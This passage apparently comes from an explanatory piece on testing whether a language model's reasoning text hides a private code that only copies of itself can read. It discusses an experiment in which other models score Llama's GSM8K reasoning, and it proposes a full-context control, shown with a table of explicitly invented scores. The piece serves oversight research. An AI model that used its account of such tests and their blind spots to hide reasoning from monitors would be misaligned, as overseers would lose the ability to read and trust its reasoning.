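Viteri and colleagues had Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 score the right answer from the GSM8K reasoning that Llama wrote during training. As training went on, the reasoning became more useful to Llama and to the other three models together. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia articles, Mistral's text became more useful to Llama.

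This is decent evidence against a private code. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that, as Viteri and colleagues argue, could hardly decode anything sophisticated. The result is weaker evidence that the reasoning transferred. If the text ends by saying that the larger frog weighs 108 pounds more, GPT-2 can make "108" more likely without following the subtraction. Either better reasoning or better-stated conclusions would raise all the models' scores together.

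If a new reader does much worse than the copy, that result is also hard to interpret. The message may depend on something that only a copy would fill in, as a cue can, or the new reader may just be worse at the task. To separate these explanations, the tester should also give each reader the full context (the message plus everything the sender had) under the same limit on computation. These are invented scores out of 100.

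| Reader | Message only | Full context | Loss without the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the sender | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| Model B | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Model C | 55 | 93 | 38 |

B and C do equally badly with the message alone. B does hardly better with the full input, so it is a weak reader and its low score is weak evidence about the message. C can do the task with the full input but not from the message alone. The copy could do it from the message alone, so it was probably supplying something from its weights that C doesn't have.

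C may also have had trouble with the format, as some of Xie and colleagues' receivers seem to have had. The tester can check by giving C a complete worked solution in the same format, without the original question. If C succeeds with that and fails with the sender's message, the format isn't the problem.

Viteri and colleagues don't report the full-context control for Mistral, Phi or GPT-2, so their curves show that the text became more useful to each model, but not how close each model came to its best possible performance.

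A different model is also only a stand-in for the person who will oversee the agents. Llama and Mistral learned from much of the same kind of text, so both may fill in a missing step that a human reader would not. Viteri and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Those tests would need the same control, since a person who can't follow the message may not have been able to follow the problem either.
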